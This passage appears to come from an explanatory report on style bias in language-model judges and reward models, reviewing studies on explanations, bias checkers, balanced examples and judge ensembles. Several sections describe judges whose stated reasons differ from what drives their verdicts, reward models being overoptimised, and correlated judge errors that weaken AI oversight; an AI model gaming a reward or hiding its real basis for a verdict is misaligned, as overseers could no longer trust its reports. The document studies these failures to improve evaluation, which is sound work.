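| InstructGPT, linking facts | 54.8 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| InstructGPT, paragraphs | 53.2 | 58.2 | 51.5 |
| InstructGPT, inference | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002, linking facts | 72.0 | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| text-davinci-002, paragraphs | 77.7 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| text-davinci-002, inference | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

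Explaining first raised the stronger model's scores on every task, by 5 to 15 points. On inference, it lowered InstructGPT's score by 15 points and also lowered the scores of the other two models, the original GPT-3 and Meta's OPT. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since the results varied with the examples in the prompt.

Work by Lampinen and colleagues from the same year is consistent with this. Ross and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations in a prompt help only larger models, and Ludan and colleagues note that in that work, hand-picked explanations helped substantially more than unfiltered ones. All these models are much weaker than today's best judges, so the losses on weak models are mainly of historical interest.

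Ye and Durrett measured accuracy and designed the fact-linking task without shortcuts, so their results don't show whether explanations make a judge ignore style. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (2023) and *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) address this question and argue that explanations can help.

Ye and Durrett also checked the models' explanations. They called an explanation consistent if it supported the model's answer, and factual if it was true to the text. On inference, 98.8% of InstructGPT's explanations were consistent, but only 62% of its answers were correct. So in at least 36.8% of cases, it gave a wrong answer and an explanation that supported that answer. On the fact-linking task, when it answered before explaining, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent and only 51.6% were factual.

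False explanations were a useful warning that the answer might be wrong. In 89.6% of those fact-linking cases, either the explanation was factual and the answer correct, or the explanation was false and the answer wrong. So if a judge rejects an answer because it "ignores the son", the teacher can check whether the answer mentions the son.

### Judges that reason before they score

Many newer judges write a critique or a list of reasons before each verdict. Researchers call them generative reward models when they are trained to supply rewards. Developers have usually trained these judges on whether the final verdict is right, regardless of the written reasons.

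In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons given by 19 recent models, acting as judges, with those of expert annotators. They used preference pairs for which the experts had written explanations. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped generic remarks. Each judge listed a fixed number of reasons, such as five, before choosing a response. Another model then matched the two lists, counting each of the judge's reasons toward at most one human point. A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of human points it recovers.

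One prompt asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called "Tips". The experts preferred response B because it named the product and kept within the limit, although it left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but its rationale cited the emoji, the clear labels and B's statement that its advertisements were under 100 characters. It made none of the experts' four points. The stronger o3 made three of them, comparing the lengths and citing the missing name. Overall, the two models chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

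Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human points. The rest of their reasoning may still be right, since a judge can give a valid reason that the experts didn't mention. A judge that lists five reasons also can't recover more than five of seven points. The comparison between models is more reliable, because a different matching model gave nearly identical scores and the ranking was similar on creative writing with other annotators.

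The researchers then used human reasons to train a judge by reinforcement learning. The reward was

R = R_verdict × R_reasons,

where R_verdict is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, so a good reason for the wrong verdict earns nothing. R_reasons is the average precision of the judge's list:

R_reasons = (1/H) Σ_k P(k) m(k).

H is the number of human points. m(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches a human point and 0 if not, and P(k) is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match one.

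Suppose the teacher's two reasons for approving the nurse answer were that it counts the father's comfort and that it considers the son. A judge that lists "The prose is clear", "It counts the father's comfort" and "It considers the son" gets (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58. If it puts the remark about prose last, it gets (1 + 1)/2 = 1. So a judge trained on this reward learns to list content reasons first, but the reward doesn't penalise a style reason that comes after all the matches.

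Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency, while the combined reward raised it from 25% to 37%. The resulting judge scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, about three points higher than judges trained on verdicts alone, and 82.0% on JudgeBench, another test of judges, about seven points higher. The gain on RM-Bench suggests better judgement on pairs with varied styles. It is weaker evidence that the judge is less biased by style, because the overall score also includes comparisons in which the correct response has the more elaborate style.

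### Reasons from a separate checker

A judge can also get its reasons from another model. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues introduced the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, a small model that reads a judge's verdict, explains whether it looks biased and, if so, prompts the judge to reconsider. They trained it on 1,670 examples of a larger model's reasoning, keeping only those that correctly identified whether the verdict was biased.

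To test for a bias towards length, they used school maths problems. They cut the correct solution down to its final number and paired it with a wrong solution of about 139 tokens. For tone, they rewrote the correct answer to a science question to sound sad or frustrated, and the wrong answers to sound cheerful. GPT-4o's accuracy, as a percentage, was:

| Test | Judge alone | Told only whether its verdict looked biased | Given the checker's reasoning |
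|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution is longer | 71.6 | 76.4 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers are more cheerful | 82.4 | 83.2 | 85.2 |

Across eight judges, the 8-billion-parameter checker raised accuracy by an average of 37.2 points on the length test and 8.5 on the tone test. Instructing a judge to avoid bias did very little. On the length test, the instruction raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 56.2% to 57.6%, while the checker raised it to 94.0%.

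Part of this gain may have little to do with bias. The checker compares the two solutions before it decides, so it may be solving the maths problem and passing on the answer. The correct solution was also always the shorter one, so a checker could do well by learning to pick the shorter one.

Yang and colleagues examined that second possibility, and their result is some of the clearest evidence in favour of explanations. They trained another checker on the same task using only the labels "biased" and "not biased". It did well on the original test, but its accuracy fell to zero when they rebuilt the length test so that the longer solution was always correct, because it had learned a shortcut of its own. The checker trained on reasoning stayed accurate on the rebuilt test.

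On outside benchmarks the gains were smaller. On the LLMBar items that Yang and colleagues used to test for length bias, the 8-billion-parameter checker raised the judges' average accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1%, though GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with it than without. A 14-billion-parameter checker raised the average to 79.2%. On JudgeBench, the smaller checker raised the average from 70.5% to 72.6%, and the larger one raised it to 77.3%. The teacher's judge would need a checker that also applies her standard, because one that checks only length can't detect whether an answer has left someone out.

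### When the stated reason is not the real one

A judge might approve an answer because its sentences are short, then write that the answer considers everyone affected. Comparing this reason with the teacher's wouldn't expose the problem, because the two reasons would match. Wang and colleagues' reward has the same weakness, because a judge could earn it by learning to write the reasons people give without basing its verdicts on them. To find out whether a judge relies on style, someone has to change an answer's style and see whether the verdict changes, or at least measure how closely the verdicts correlate with style.

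In Ludan and colleagues' length experiment, GPT-3 wrote a reason before each verdict on the offensive posts. The human explanations it had learned from were about what a post implies, for example that women are not competent, yet its verdicts had a correlation of 0.67 with length. On factual claims the correlation was only 0.33, so after the same training, style can influence verdicts to very different degrees, even though the reasons are supposed to be about content. Ludan and colleagues use explanations only as a training signal and do not claim that they reveal how a model reached its verdict.

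The formula for writing the explanation first shows how a judge can still rely on a shortcut. In training, the judge reads the teacher's explanation before it predicts the verdict, but on a new answer it has to write the explanation itself. If heavy prose in the answer makes the judge more likely to begin its explanation with "It never asks", style influences the verdict even though the verdict follows from the stated reason.

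The teacher can look for this with the style edits she already uses for testing. She gives the judge the plain answer about the nurse and its heavy rewrite, both of which consider the son, and compares the reasons as well as the verdicts:

| Verdict on the heavy version | Reason the judge gives | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | "It considers the son." | The judge may be relying on content |
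| Reject | "The prose is hard to follow." | It relies on style and admits it |
| Reject | "It ignores the son." | Style has affected what it reports about the content |
| Reject | "It considers the father and the son." | The verdict doesn't follow from the reason |

She can catch the false claim in the third row by reading the answer, even without a second version. The top row is less conclusive, because a judge that approves everything could give the same reason.

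For the last two rows, she can also write the start of the judge's response herself. If she supplies "It considers the father's comfort and what the son will have to live with" and the judge then approves the heavy version, its verdict depends on the reason, and the error is in how it reads heavy prose. If it still rejects the answer, something else is determining the verdict, and better explanations in the prompt may not help.

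Asking the judge for reasons that she can check would also help. The judge could name each person the lie affects and quote the words that take that person's interests into account before giving a verdict. A program can confirm that the quotations are real, which leaves her to decide whether they do take those interests into account.

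## Can a style-balanced choice of examples break the link between wording and label?

The ethics teacher can also weaken the sentence rule without rewriting or explaining anything, by choosing training answers so that plain prose is equally common among those she approves and those she rejects. Her 20 answers form a two-by-two table:

| | Plain prose | Heavy prose |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 8 | 2 |
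| Rejected | 3 | 7 |

The sentence rule labels 15 of these answers correctly. If all four cells were the same size, it would label only half correctly, which is no better than guessing.

### Discarding, collecting and reweighting

The smallest cell holds two answers, so cutting every cell to two leaves 8 of the 20 answers. She can keep 10 if she requires only that plain prose be equally common under both verdicts, with three plain and two heavy answers for each.

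Discarding labels also makes chance correlations worse. By cutting down to eight labels, she would remove one rule that is right 75% of the time, but about 8 in 1,000 irrelevant features would by chance give a rule that is right on all eight.

Filling every cell to eight instead takes 12 more answers: six heavy ones that she approves, five plain ones that she rejects, and one heavy one that she rejects. Only one answer in ten is both heavy and approved, so she would have to label about 60 new answers to find six. A program could first sort the answers by style. She approves 2 in 9 heavy answers and rejects 3 in 11 plain ones, so she would then need to read about 27 heavy answers and 18 plain ones. That saves her only about 15 answers because the program can't predict her verdict.

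She could also keep all 20 answers and weight each one by 1 divided by the size of its cell, so that the four cells count equally. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², then gives about 14.5 answers, well above eight, but the experiments below show that the weights have no effect on some models.

### Matching pairs before labelling them

When a judge compares two answers, the teacher can pair answers of similar sentence length or perplexity before she reads them. The judge then can't use sentence length to pick a winner, and the teacher doesn't have to discard any labels.

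She can also build pairs from the answers she has already labelled. If all 20 address the same dilemma, there are 100 ways to pair an approved answer with a rejected one:

| Pair | Number |
|---|---|
| Both plain | 24 |
| Both heavy | 14 |
| Plain answer beats heavy | 56 |
| Heavy answer beats plain | 6 |

In the 62 pairs of mixed style, the plain answer wins 90% of the time, so choosing pairs at random would strengthen the shortcut. The other 38 pairs are matched in style, but they provide less evidence than 38 independent comparisons because each includes one of the five answers that break the pattern. If the two heavy answers she approved both quote a philosopher, the judge may learn from 14 of the 38 pairs to reward quoting philosophers.

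Matched pairs also can't remove a preference the judge already has. Suppose the judge scores content and style separately, and the probability that the first answer wins is

σ(w_c Δc + w_s Δs),

where Δc and Δs are the differences in content and style, and w_c and w_s are the weights on them. In a matched pair, Δs = 0, so training leaves w_s where it was. A judge that preferred familiar text beforehand will still prefer it.

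To reduce w_s, the teacher needs mirrored pairs, in which the better answer is plainer in one and heavier in the other. If the content difference contributes m to both scores and the style difference adds d to one and subtracts it from the other, the combined loss is

−log σ(m + d) − log σ(m − d).

When m = 1, the loss is 0.63 at d = 0 and 0.82 at d = 1, so training pushes the style weight towards zero. The teacher could add the six pairs in which the heavy answer wins and six in which the plain answer wins. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) generates new response pairs to separate content from length, instead of selecting existing ones.

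### More style features mean many more cells

Each additional yes/no style feature doubles the number of cells. The table below assumes that each feature points to the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of the others. The rarest cells are those in which every feature points to the wrong verdict.

| Style features | Cells | Texts needed for two per cell | Labels needed, on average, to find one text in a given rarest cell |
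|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 50 |
| 3 | 16 | 32 | 250 |
| 5 | 64 | 128 | 6,250 |

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges for 12 biases, including length and sycophancy, and finds that even strong judges are highly susceptible to several. Crossing 12 yes/no features with the verdict would create 8,192 cells.

Balancing each feature separately takes far fewer texts. The teacher could make plain prose equally common under both verdicts, then do the same for long answers. But this doesn't balance combinations. If she approved short answers in plain prose and long answers in heavy prose, and rejected the rest, each feature could be balanced and the two together would still predict every verdict.

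### What balancing does for trained classifiers

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared simple forms of balancing on four standard datasets in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They treated each combination of label and shortcut feature as a group and scored a model by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. In Waterbirds, models must tell water birds from land birds, and the shortcut is the background. The groups hold 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 pictures, and the two smallest show land birds on water and water birds on land. The other tasks are recognising blond hair in photographs (with gender as the shortcut), natural language inference (negation), and detecting toxic comments (mentions of social groups).

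| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Ordinary training | Discarding | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 85.5 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 162,770 | 1,387 | 79.7 | 85.6 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 206,175 | 1,521 | 67.6 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 78.0 |
| Toxic comments | 269,038 | 12,731 | 61.3 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 69.9 |

The last four columns give accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO is a more complicated method that keeps shifting weight to whichever group the model currently handles worst. Discarding examples did about as well as group DRO on three of the datasets, even though it left only 224 of the 4,795 bird pictures.

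Inference is the exception. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation, so balancing by discarding examples removed over 95% of the data to eliminate a shortcut that affected few pairs. *When More is Less* (2023) reports a similar drawback in medical data from two hospitals. Balancing the disease rates often helped, but not always, and it helped more consistently when the compared training sets were the same size.

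Idrissi and colleagues also found that equalising only the labels by discarding examples did not help. Accuracy on the worst group averaged 69.6%, against 73.5% with ordinary training. The teacher's even split of ten approvals and ten rejections therefore does not protect her against a style shortcut.

Reweighting also needs strong regularisation, such as penalising large parameters or stopping training early. With only weak regularisation, reweighting lost 12 points and discarding lost 1.5. If a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, long training leads it to the same boundary whatever positive weights the examples have. A probe trained on thousands of activations from each of only 20 answers can separate them perfectly.

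Every method used a separate validation set with group labels to choose its settings. Without those labels, accuracy on the worst group fell by 10 to 24 points. The teacher would need extra answers from every cell to build such a validation set. Even the smallest balanced training set in the study was 28 times the size of her set of eight answers.

### Balancing only the last step

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on all the unbalanced data, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on balanced data. The balanced set contained every validation example from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others. They trained the last layer on ten such sets and averaged the resulting weights.

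| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Blond hair | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Inference | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

This study used the same very unequal training groups as the previous one. Part of the gain probably comes from having group labels at all. When Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings, ordinary training reached 79.7% on the worst hair-colour group, compared with 46.9% in this study.

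The method works because a network can learn the right feature without relying on it. When the background always matched the bird in training, the network scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test pictures. It scored 94% when the same birds were shown against plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

This is the training result closest to the teacher's problem, because a probe is also a new last layer on a model that stays fixed. It suggests that she should save her balanced answers for the probe and not worry about balance in the language model's training text. However, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it could help the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious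 correlations.

### Balanced examples in a prompt

A model that reads examples in a prompt doesn't have to treat them as a trained classifier would. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* tested this with prompts of 16 labelled texts. At first, two features matched every label, such as whether one sentence follows from another and whether the second sentence is the shorter. The researchers then replaced half of the examples with texts in which only the intended feature matched the label, so the other feature was right on 8 of the 16. They also tried other ways to point the model to the intended feature:

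| Prompt | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Both features fit every example | 39.5 | 59.1 |
| Half of the examples replaced | 52.4 | 68.5 |
| Instruction naming the intended feature | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Explanation with each example | 53.9 | 66.0 |

The figures show how often, in percent, the model followed the intended feature on test texts where the two features disagreed. They are averaged over inference, questions about a passage and toxic comments. Even with balanced examples, the stronger model followed the wrong feature almost a third of the time. A plain instruction worked slightly better for that model than balanced examples did.

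The balanced examples helped least when the model already strongly preferred another feature. When the researchers tried to make text-davinci-002 sort inference pairs by length, it did so on only 40.1% of the test pairs, even with half of the examples replaced. That resistance would help a teacher who wants to reward content but hinder one who wants concise answers.

A single example can introduce a shortcut. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a meaningless word or sentence to the examples with one label, then added it to test texts with the other label. With four examples in the prompt, the planted sentence cut the accuracy of OPT-13B, a model from Meta, from 96.0% to 62.3% on short film reviews. Smaller OPT models usually lost less. Writing the examples in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible also created a shortcut. In prompts with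 eight examples, planting the sentence in one of them lowered accuracy more than planting it in four. A teacher with a short prompt should therefore check every example for unusual wording, as well as counting how many are plain.

### Choosing examples the judge gets wrong

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, chose examples to counter a judge's preference for probable text. They measured the bias as the rank correlation between a text's likelihood and how far the judge's score exceeded the human one. To find the most useful examples, they put both quantities on a scale from −1 to 1 and ranked the texts by

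|L + U|,

where L is likelihood and U is overrating. A probable text that the judge overrated, with L = 0.8 and U = 0.6, gets 1.4. A probable text that it underrated, with L = 0.8 and U = −0.6, gets only 0.2. Improbable texts that the judge underrated also rank highly. They put the top eight texts in the prompt with their human scores and compared the results with those from eight random examples:

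| Judge and task | Bias, random examples | Bias, chosen examples | Agreement with people, random | Agreement with people, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, sentences written from data | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B, sentences written from data | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, grammar correction | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B, grammar correction | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

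Agreement, also a rank correlation, rose in all four cases, but only Llama 2 lost most of its bias, and only on one task. GPT-3.5's likelihoods aren't available, so the researchers used Llama 2's as an approximation.

The method uses only eight examples, but for the first task the researchers chose them from about 2,280 texts that people had already scored. The teacher could try a smaller version by running the judge on her 20 answers without any examples. She could then add to the prompt the familiar answers it wrongly approved and the unfamiliar ones it wrongly rejected.

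She has to balance the verdicts as well as the style. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B four labelled examples and had it decide whether answers to questions about videos were correct. When one or two of the four examples were accepted, the model's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate. When three were accepted, it accepted 86.0% of the answers in one dataset, where people accepted 56.5%, and 83.0% in another, where people accepted 63.5%. This last result comes from a single skewed set of examples, which also had a different mix of questions.

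Giving the judge two examples of each verdict corrected its overall leniency, because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections then roughly cancelled out. It still disagreed with people on 59 to 82 of every 200 answers. Measured accuracy also depended on which examples were used. When the prompts held a single example, which also guided the model writing the answers, swapping it for another raised accuracy from 53.1% to as high as 71.2%. Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging over at least four sets of examples.

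### Can balancing go too far?

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing can't remove every spurious correlation. Its example is a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are favourable and "very bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model could memorise the two-word phrases and then mistake "not very good" for praise. Balancing the phrases as well would mean giving "very good" both labels, which would leave nothing to learn. The paper leaves open whether there is a useful intermediate level of balancing and whether an algorithm could find it.

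They also doubt that full balance is desirable. Readers rely on default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, and these would count as errors in a perfectly balanced dataset. The teacher's judge needs such assumptions too, because a student may write that the son will learn of the lie at the funeral without adding that this would hurt him.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, where a default assumption does harm. The teacher can avoid much of the second problem by balancing only sentence length and familiarity, and leaving words like "son" and "funeral" alone. But she has to know which features are irrelevant, as Jacob Eisenstein argued the same year in *Informativeness and Invariance*. A few balanced examples in a prompt also don't erase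 what a model learned from its original training. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend learning from few examples, partly because a model then sees fewer of the annotators' habits, but the planted-sentence experiments show that this isn't a reliable defence.

Length is a harder case, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, balanced three sets of preference pairs so that, at each difference in length, the longer response won about as often as the shorter one. They then trained reward models on them:

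| Preference pairs | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation of score with length, ordinary | Correlation of score with length, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to open questions (WebGPT) | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Technical answers (Stack) | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Machine-labelled dialogues (RLCD) | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, the balanced model did little better than guessing. On the dialogues, balancing lowered performance by seven points and barely reduced the length bias. Researchers still use balancing, sometimes with other methods. For example, *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) adds a length penalty during training.

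Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found a smaller loss of accuracy on WebGPT with another model, from 62.2% to 59.1%. Errors fell from 64.2% to 37.2% on pairs they call length-neutral, but rose from 19.5% to 44.3% on length-sensitive pairs. They conclude that balancing suppresses a legitimate preference for detail. However, they sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the winning and losing responses, so a model that stops favouring length will almost inevitably do better on one group and worse on the other, whether or not the questions called for detail.

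Lower accuracy is also expected if length still correlates with people's choices in the test pairs, for the same reason that even perfect edits reduced accuracy in the linear model. The drop shows that length helped to predict those choices, but not that it was a good reason for them. Bu and colleagues' own method scores each response separately for quality and length, and learns from the question how much length should count. It reached 63.2% accuracy with almost no overall correlation between score and length.

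### Style features nobody measured

Balancing affects only the features that someone has measured and any that vary with them. Suppose 70% of the answers the teacher approves open by restating the question, compared with 30% of those she rejects, whether the prose is plain or heavy. If she collects 32 answers balanced for prose, about 11 of the 16 approved answers and 5 of the 16 rejected ones will still open that way. A judge that approved only the answers that open this way would still be right about 70% of the time. Counterfactual edits would have balanced this feature too, provided she left the openings unchanged. Removing one shortcut may even make a judge rely more on another, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution.

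A feature can remain a shortcut even after balancing if it is measured crudely. Suppose the teacher calls an answer plain when its sentences average fewer than 15 words. The plain answers she approves might average nine words per sentence, while the plain answers she rejects average 14. Her table would be balanced, but shorter sentences would still predict approval among the plain answers. Matching approved and rejected answers on average sentence length avoids this, but finding close matches takes a larger pool of answers.

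## What does combining several judges correct, and what does it leave?

The ethics teacher could also combine the scores or votes of several judges, which researchers call an ensemble. This works well against mistakes the judges make independently of one another. But if all the judges favour plain prose, the ensemble will too, and perhaps more consistently than any one of them.

### The arithmetic of averaging

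Suppose M judges score the same answers. Each judge's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of their summed errors is Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M.

Adding judges shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/M but leaves ρσ² alone. The table shows the result for σ² = 1:

| Correlation between judges | 1 judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | 20 judges | No limit |
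|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance, M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ). For example, five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

The variance does not include any error that is the same on every answer. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of three models graded other models' diagnoses and was consistently stricter than expert panels. Averaging the three models' scores could not correct this, so the researchers later calibrated the jury on 300 expert scores. A constant offset is fairly harmless, since it doesn't change which of two answers scores higher.

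Averaging several judges doesn't remove a style preference they all share, and it can make the resulting errors more common. Suppose a callous answer in plain prose competes with a considerate one in heavy prose, and every judge scores the callous answer 0.5 higher on average because of its style. If the random noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 1, a single judge picks the callous answer 69% of the time. Averaging five judges with independent noise raises this to 87%. When both answers are equally plain and the considerate one has the 0.5 advantage, averaging raises the rate of correct choices from 69% to 87%. The ensemble could therefore score better than any of its members on an ordinary test while more often choosing the plainly written callous answers that worry the teacher.

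Her judges would probably share the preference, because they would all learn from the same 20 answers, and the sentence rule is right about 15 of them. Giving each judge a different half of the answers would help with chance correlations, but each judge would then have only ten labels and more chance correlations to learn.

### Averaging reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same preference pairs, varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. They used a much larger reward model in place of people to label the pairs and check the results. They then used the small models to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses to a prompt. Selecting from so many responses tends to favour ones that a judge overrates, so quality can start to fall even as the judge's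 scores rise, a problem called overoptimisation.

They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

mean − λ × variance.

These invented scores show how the three can differ, with λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Five judges' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate, heavy prose | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
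| Callous, one judge fooled | 0.5, 0.6, 1.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Callous, all judges fooled | 0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The mean ranks both callous answers above the considerate one. The other two rules reject the callous answer that only one judge overrated, but none of the three rules rejects the callous answer that all five judges overrated.

In the experiment, ensembles improved the chosen responses by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the pairs. With those wrong labels, the plain mean still led to overoptimisation, while the two cautious rules did not. But the mislabelling was random, and the researchers did not plant a style shortcut, which would have pushed all five models in the same direction.

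To examine what ensemble members still have in common, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023, *Helping or Herding?*) pretrained five copies of a small language model from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences. The 25 resulting reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

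That variety was useful. When the researchers used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, an ensemble of five separately pretrained models beat the original system's summaries 90.0% of the time. An ensemble that shared its pretraining managed 87.3%, and the average single model 85.3%. (A larger reward model trained on the same data decided the winners, so it may have shared some of their errors.)

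When the researchers trained chatbots and summarisers on the ensembles' scores, the members' shared biases became obvious. About 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the chatbot's human preference data were lists, but after training, about half of the chatbot's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original text, although people had only slightly preferred longer summaries. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, training on the individual reward models had much the same effect as training on the ensemble, so there was no disagreement between members for a cautious rule to penalise. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result, that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, training converges on the chatbot favoured by the biased average.

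### Panels of language models

A panel of models from different companies should have less in common than copies of one model. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models: Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. In three tests, the judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. In another, the judges compared chatbots' responses, and the researchers checked the resulting ranking against one based on human votes.

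| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Best single small model | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The first three columns show agreement with people (kappa), and the last shows a correlation. The panel did better than GPT-4 on all four tests and cost seven to eight times less. But on the factual questions it beat its best member by at most 0.014, and on HotpotQA, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. Part of GPT-4's weakness came from the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

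Panels help with self-preference. Each model family favours different text, so on a panel drawn from three families, only one judge in three favours any given writer. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy that each judge assigned to various chatbots with the accuracy that people assigned. The gap varied least for the panel (a standard deviation of 2.2 points) and most for GPT-3.5 (6.1 points).

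Voting can't cancel a preference that all the judges share. The three commercial judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the flattering response about 80% of the time. If each did so independently at that rate, their majority would choose it about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), and if they always agreed, it would do so 80% of the time. Shared preferences seem to be common. Across the five style features in the same study, having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's.

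### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies.

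Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to the teacher's task. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, slightly above the 0.6 in the example. This figure may be too high, because the researchers measured errors against human ratings. If a person misjudges a résumé, every model that judges it correctly appears to make the same mistake.

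Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend across 130 models. More accurate models were more similar to each other, even after allowing for the overlap that two accurate models would have by chance. They also found that judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Excluding a judge's own text from a comparison therefore doesn't ensure that the judge is impartial.

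Newer studies measure how these overlaps affect a panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on preference pairs from RewardBench and on three inference datasets, where the majority label of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority vote would be if the models kept their individual error patterns but erred independently.

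| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
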